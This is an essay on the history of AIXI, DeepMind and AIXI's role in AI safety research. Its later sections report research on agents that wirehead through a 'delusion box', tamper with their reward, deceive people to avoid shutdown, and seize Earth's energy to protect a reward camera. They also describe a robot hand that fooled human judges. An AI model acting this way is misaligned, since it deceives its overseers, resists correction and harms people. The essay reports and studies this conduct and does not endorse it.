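He overstated the case. In Pacman, one cycle takes 26 bits and the agent based its predictions on roughly the last 96, so it remembered fewer than four moves. It planned four moves ahead. Because it could not compute the long plans that make AIXI explore, the team had it make random moves while it learned. The tests show that the parts of AIXI can work together on a small scale, but the agent lacks most of the generality that made the theory interesting.

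### Which environments count as simple?

A faster computer would not help with choosing how much weight to give each environment. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They call simplicity vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also ask why scientists should settle on one hypothesis when they could report what follows from each plausible one.

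This last complaint does not apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. The complaint about likelihood is stronger. Legg and Hutter correctly point out that nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments, so some must count for more. It follows that very long programs must, on the whole, receive small weights, but not that each extra bit should halve the weight or that the weights match the world we live in. The measure makes Occam's razor part of the definition of intelligence, and anyone who disagrees can choose other weights and get a different ranking.

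Kolmogorov complexity gives simplicity an exact meaning, but only relative to a chosen programming language, or in the theory's terms a universal Turing machine. In 2001 Hutter wrote that AIXI depended only "slightly" on this choice. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that this was wrong in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by constructing languages that make AIXI behave absurdly.

Their main example works like a religious dogma. It uses any computable rule of conduct, however foolish, and a language in which one very short program describes a world that is normal as long as the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again after the first lapse. If the language gives this world ten times the weight of everything else together, disobedience is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on a scale where the best possible life earns 1. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from obeying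 will obey. It will never find out that the threat is empty, because an obedient agent sees the same things whether or not the threat is real. If the rule is to predict every third bit correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI scores 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

A bad choice of language does limited harm to a pure predictor, because its beliefs don't affect which data it receives, and the data soon correct them. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so a wrong belief can lead it to avoid the evidence that would correct it. The choice of language also undermines the intelligence measure. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a language in which it scores close to the maximum. They also prove that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so this property, AIXI's best-known distinction, doesn't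 set it apart from other agents.

Requiring a "natural" language, meaning one into which programs from an ordinary language translate with little added length, does not rule out the dogma. With a threshold of 0.1, the rigged language can run any ordinary program with at most four extra bits. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the related point that such requirements only move the problem to the choice of the ordinary language. Forcing the agent to explore helps more. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's students, designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whatever the language. But it must sometimes take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be damaging or dangerous.

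This objection weakened the theory more than the other two did. AIXI still describes precisely what an ideal agent would do given certain starting beliefs, but it no longer shows which starting beliefs an agent should have. Υ is also more a family of scores than a single score.

### DeepMind

Legg met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. "No company had the vision and focus that I was looking for," Legg recalls in USI's *Shane Legg, Co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist, Google DeepMind* (2024). They wrote a business plan and found private investors in Britain and the United States.

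On 26 January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for around 500 million dollars, after Facebook had also shown interest. By then, as USI reported, Wierstra, Graves and Schaul also worked there, though Schaul had joined only the year before. Schmidhuber's comment on the sale was about neural networks and did not mention AIXI. He praised Legg for combining business sense with a knowledge of deep learning.

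Legg calls the technical experience he gained at IDSIA "critical" for his role at DeepMind, listing neural networks, theoretical AI, reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms and path optimisation. This is good evidence that the laboratory trained him well, but he does not single out the theory on which he wrote his thesis.

### Hundreds of arcade games

In February 2012 Hutter wrote about the hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s besides Pacman. "It would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn them all" by trial and error, he wrote, and he thought a variant of the Monte Carlo agent might do it. In December 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. By 2015 the company had extended the test to 49 games, using the same design and settings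 for all of them but training a new network for each.

The method, called a deep Q-network, does not draw on AIXI's techniques. A convolutional network looks at the last four frames and estimates, for each joystick movement, the total reward to come. Suppose a move earns 1 point, and the network's highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 10. If future rewards count for 1% less with each step, the target for the first move is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimate closer to that target. The program stores its past moves and learns from random samples of them. Unlike AIXI, it has no list of possible environments, does not favour shorter programs, does not plan ahead, and explores by moving at random. Christopher Watkins had described Q-learning, the learning rule it uses, in Cambridge in 1989, and Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained a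 neural network to play backgammon well by a related method in the early 1990s.

The influence that can be documented came through people. Graves, Wierstra and Silver co-wrote the 2013 paper with four others. Joel Veness, first author of the AIXI approximation, had helped build the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that turned Atari games into a standard test. He later joined DeepMind and, like Legg, co-wrote the 2015 paper. Veness and Silver had worked with Hutter, but not in Lugano, so part of this link runs through Australia.

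The Atari work aimed for a single agent that could act in many environments with only observations and reward to guide it, which looks like an application of Legg's definition of intelligence. Legg had spent four years on that definition before co-founding the company, and he plausibly helped steer it towards such a test. But reinforcement learning researchers outside IDSIA also wanted general agents, and neither Legg's account of the founding nor the design of the program shows whether his definition influenced the choice. AIXI may have helped DeepMind choose its goal, but it did not provide a method for building the agent.

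### The theory, Hutter and Legg since then

According to his homepage, Hutter is a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor in Canberra, where he went when he left IDSIA in 2006. He also runs a contest with a €500,000 prize fund for compressing a large extract from Wikipedia. The contest is based on the theory that a program must find the regularities in a text to store it in less space, and that finding regularities is most of what intelligence requires.

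In 2024 he and two co-authors published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and a website for researchers in the field followed in 2025. His recent papers, listed in the bibliography *Marcus Hutter*, examine gaps in the original theory. One from May 2025 is about embeddedness. AIXI's formula places the agent outside its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it acts on. Another, from August, is about games between several such agents. AIXI considers only computable environments, but a world containing a second AIXI is not computable, so neither agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one. A third paper uses ideas about learning to learn to study how language models adapt to a prompt.

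In April 2024, Legg was Google DeepMind's Chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) Scientist. He told USI that he oversaw much of the company's research direction and helped to hire its researchers. His definition of intelligence is still a starting point for debate. When Dominitz and Manski revised their paper in May 2026, they again chose it from the vast literature on intelligence to examine in detail.

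## AIXI in AI safety research, and the alumni's views on the danger from AI

Researchers can study AIXI even though nobody can run it, because its formula determines every action once the programming language and the lifetime are fixed. They can ask what a perfect reward maximiser would do and sometimes prove the answer. To find out what a large neural network would do, they mostly have to test it.

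In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. Its reward depends partly on its battery and the condition of its body, and partly on a human teacher. He gave a mathematical argument that the robot would listen to the teacher. He thought it would probably commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after death. He compared hacking its own reward to a person taking drugs, and thought the robot probably wouldn't do it because it would soon die and lose all later reward, though he also pointed readers to a paper that had reached a different answer. He left open whether the robot would threaten the teacher to get more reward, and whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or a psychopath.

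### The delusion box

That paper is *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Ring gave IDSIA as his address and Orseau gave an institute in Paris, so the argument comes at least partly from the Lugano laboratory. Schmidhuber also co-edited the conference volume in which the paper appeared.

Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and the world. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show itself anything. The reward, a number from 0 to 1, arrives through the same channel, so the agent can set that too.

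Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore prefer the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will start cheating by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it will start by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be that sure.

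Two other kinds of agent also use the box. An agent that judges whether it has reached its goal by what it observes will fake the observations when that is quicker than doing the work. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself. It resembles the curious agents Schmidhuber has proposed since 1990.

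In the second half of the paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau take a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always receives a reward of 0. While the original code runs, the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent maximises reward by keeping its code intact. The best reward maximiser therefore behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

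This undercuts Hutter's reason for expecting the robot to stay off drugs. A human addict may lose the ability to look after himself, but this agent falsifies only its reward and still observes the world accurately, so it can watch for threats. Ring and Orseau note that the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine wouldn't prevent the cheating either, because a proof only has to show that a change brings more reward.

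Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these are not complete proofs. This matters little for the reward maximiser, because an agent that values only its reward signal will, almost by definition, take any easy way to maximise it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, illustrates this with a small grid where one square lets the agent alter its sensors and raise every reward to about 10^16.

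Hibbard's remedy is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that values cups of tea in its model can predict that painting a teacup on its camera lens will produce no tea. The remedy requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while drying his hair. A harder problem is that the designer still has to identify which part of the agent's learned model represents tea.

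Hutter took up the problem with his student Tom Everitt. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they treat reward as evidence about what people want, so a sensor stuck at 1 is worthless because it reads 1 whatever people want. Their *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates changing the reward function from feeding it false inputs. To remove the incentive to change the reward function, the agent can judge its plans by the one it has now. An agent that currently values diamonds then gains nothing by rewriting itself to value rocks. As an example of false inputs, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The remedy for false inputs is close to Hibbard's and bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world, not on the sensor reading.

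### How an agent might come to want the signal

Ring and Orseau start with an agent that values its reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that starts out not knowing what its reward is for would also interfere with how that reward is provided.

In The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Hutter explain the argument using an imagined magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that reward follows the number on the box or that it follows the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, which rules out the first hypothesis.

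The test is worth running even if the agent doubts the camera hypothesis. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and it gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If that hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.4 at each later step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, compared with a loss of 0.6 from the test.

From then on, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 for ever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human will damage the camera, so the agent competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth. If it wins, none is left for them. The argument has six premises:

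1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. The test is cheap.
5. An agent with many possible actions can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one when winning is possible.

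The fourth premise fails for short-sighted agents. If the agent in the example cared about only the next five steps, it would expect to gain 0.2 and lose 0.6, so it would leave the camera alone. But such an agent is of little use for a project that takes years. Cohen accepts that the third premise can fail too. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth with a memory cell that records wins. He expects this protection to disappear once agents work in the physical world and have to model it anyway.

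Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, dispute a more basic premise of the argument. Reward changes a system during training, they say, but the system need not want reward, just as people can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still not take it. Cohen replies that an agent that must master an unfamiliar video game in 50 attempts has to work out where the score comes from and pursue it deliberately. This shows that capable agents will sometimes pursue a score, but not that they will value it above everything else. AIXI does so because its formula maximizes only reward. Whether trained networks would do the same is an empirical question that the 2022 argument cannot settle.

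The argument still has influential defenders. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose authors include Cohen and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, concedes that a simple agent may only associate reward with doing what people want. But it argues that a smarter agent might notice that every past success consisted of a high number in a memory location. The agent would then have a reason to deceive people even before it could take control of that location, because they might switch it off.

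### From Canberra to learning from human preferences

Everitt and Jan Leike both took their doctorates with Hutter in Canberra and then joined DeepMind. Leike's work on badly chosen programming languages weakened AIXI's claim to be optimal. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Neither Everitt nor Leike was at IDSIA, so the laboratory influenced them through Hutter.

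In 2017 Leike and Legg co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Paul Christiano of OpenAI, the first author, and others. In its method, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. A neural network learns to assign rewards so that the preferred clip usually gets the higher one. The agent then learns to maximise this predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

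A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, less than an hour's work for a person. It is hard to write a reward for that movement by hand. Developers later applied the method to language models, using written answers instead of clips, and it helped turn them into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still describes fitting a network to people's choices as common practice. Companies now combine this method with comparisons made by other AI models and, in mathematics and programming, with automatic checks of the answer.

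The method combines deep reinforcement learning with a rule, taken from a 1952 statistical model, that turns two rewards into a probability of preference. It takes nothing technical from AIXI, neither the mixture of all programs nor the preference for short ones. AIXI research did contribute people who had already thought hard about how reward can go wrong. It also describes a weakness that the method did not remove, which is that an agent can earn reward by manipulating what the camera sees, as in the example of the paper in front of the camera. A milder case occurred in one of OpenAI's experiments, where a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the human judges approved.

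### Legg and Schmidhuber in 2011

Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers questions about the dangers of AI between 2011 and 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* lists Legg and Schmidhuber, who received similar but not identical questions. Schmidhuber's answers appeared in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* in June 2011.

| Question | Legg | Schmidhuber |
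|---|---|---|
| Could badly made AI wipe us out? | Within a year of human-level AI, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | "Low for the next few months" |
| Could AI improve itself to far above human level within days? | Could be very fast or impossible; people would probably do the first scaling up | Probability "high for the next few decades" |
| Must we first prove that it will be friendly? | Hard to do before anyone knows how it will work | Such attempts "seem doomed" |
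| Do researchers worry enough? | Too little, but sudden panic could start an arms race | Some are interested, most think it irrelevant for now |
| How does it compare with other dangers? | The greatest this century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen | Less predictable |

Schmidhuber expected the faster change, partly because he thought his group's own work was "almost there". In 2026 he wrote that self-improving software had become practical but that full self-improvement would also need hardware that improves itself, which suggests the change would take longer than days.

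In his interview answer about AI friendliness, he argued that once somebody publishes a workable recipe for such machines, many users will give them different goals, often in conflict with human ones. He said competition for resources will decide which machines multiply, and the survivors will define what counts as good.

### Where they stand now

Legg has kept 2028 as his forecast date but now applies it to a less demanding level of AI. In December 2011 he again put the mean of his forecast for human-level AI at 2028 and the most likely year at 2025. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds that an agent able to handle the mental tasks most people typically perform would exist by 2028. He expected full AGI, which could also do things such as devise new scientific theories, three to six years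 later. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reports that he gave the same odds in September 2026 and rejected claims from OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived.

In 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two years later he co-wrote a 145-page DeepMind paper on safety. Fortune (2025) noted that the paper did not spell out how AGI might cause extinction. It dealt mostly with countermeasures, including using AI to help people check the work of other AI, and monitoring and restricting a model as if it might be hostile, in case its training has failed. In September 2026 Legg became a director of the new DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that capabilities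 must not advance faster than safety controls. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed slowing, but not pausing, the release of the most advanced models, which Legg called "worth considering".

Schmidhuber rejects predictions of doom from AI. In May 2023 he told The Guardian that nobody should stop AI, and that nobody could, because countries with different goals would not keep to a moratorium. He said about 95% of the research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier, and that the tools that help bad actors can also be used against them. He worried much more about nuclear bombs. In 2017 he told the same newspaper that machines far cleverer than people will have little reason to fight us. He expected them to be interested mostly in one another, as people are, and about as interested in us as we are in ants. He said they will also have better places to go, since the Earth receives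 less than a billionth of the sun's light and most raw materials are elsewhere in space.

Hutter's position is harder to reconcile with his former colleague's. In 2022 he and Cohen wrote in The Conversation that humanity would probably not survive the release of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. They limited the claim to this kind of machine and gave no date. They asked researchers to design agents that break at least one of their argument's premises, and suggested possibly banning agents that use a great deal of computation to plan far ahead in places where people live.

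Hutter and Schmidhuber's first disagreement is over whether an advanced AI would ever have enough resources. Schmidhuber assumes that machines will leave the Earth alone when more resources are available elsewhere. The agent in Hutter and Cohen's argument would take all of the sun's light, including the billionth that reaches Earth, because each extra joule makes its camera slightly safer. Even a machine bound for space would have to start on Earth, among people able to switch it off. The comparison with ants is not very reassuring either, since builders destroy anthills without any hostility to ants.

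They also disagree about whether anyone can choose which machines get built. Hutter and Cohen think the developers are still few enough to be persuaded, and Legg's interest in slower releases rests on a similar assumption. Schmidhuber thinks competition makes such a choice impossible. He may be right, but having less control over AI would not make it less dangerous.
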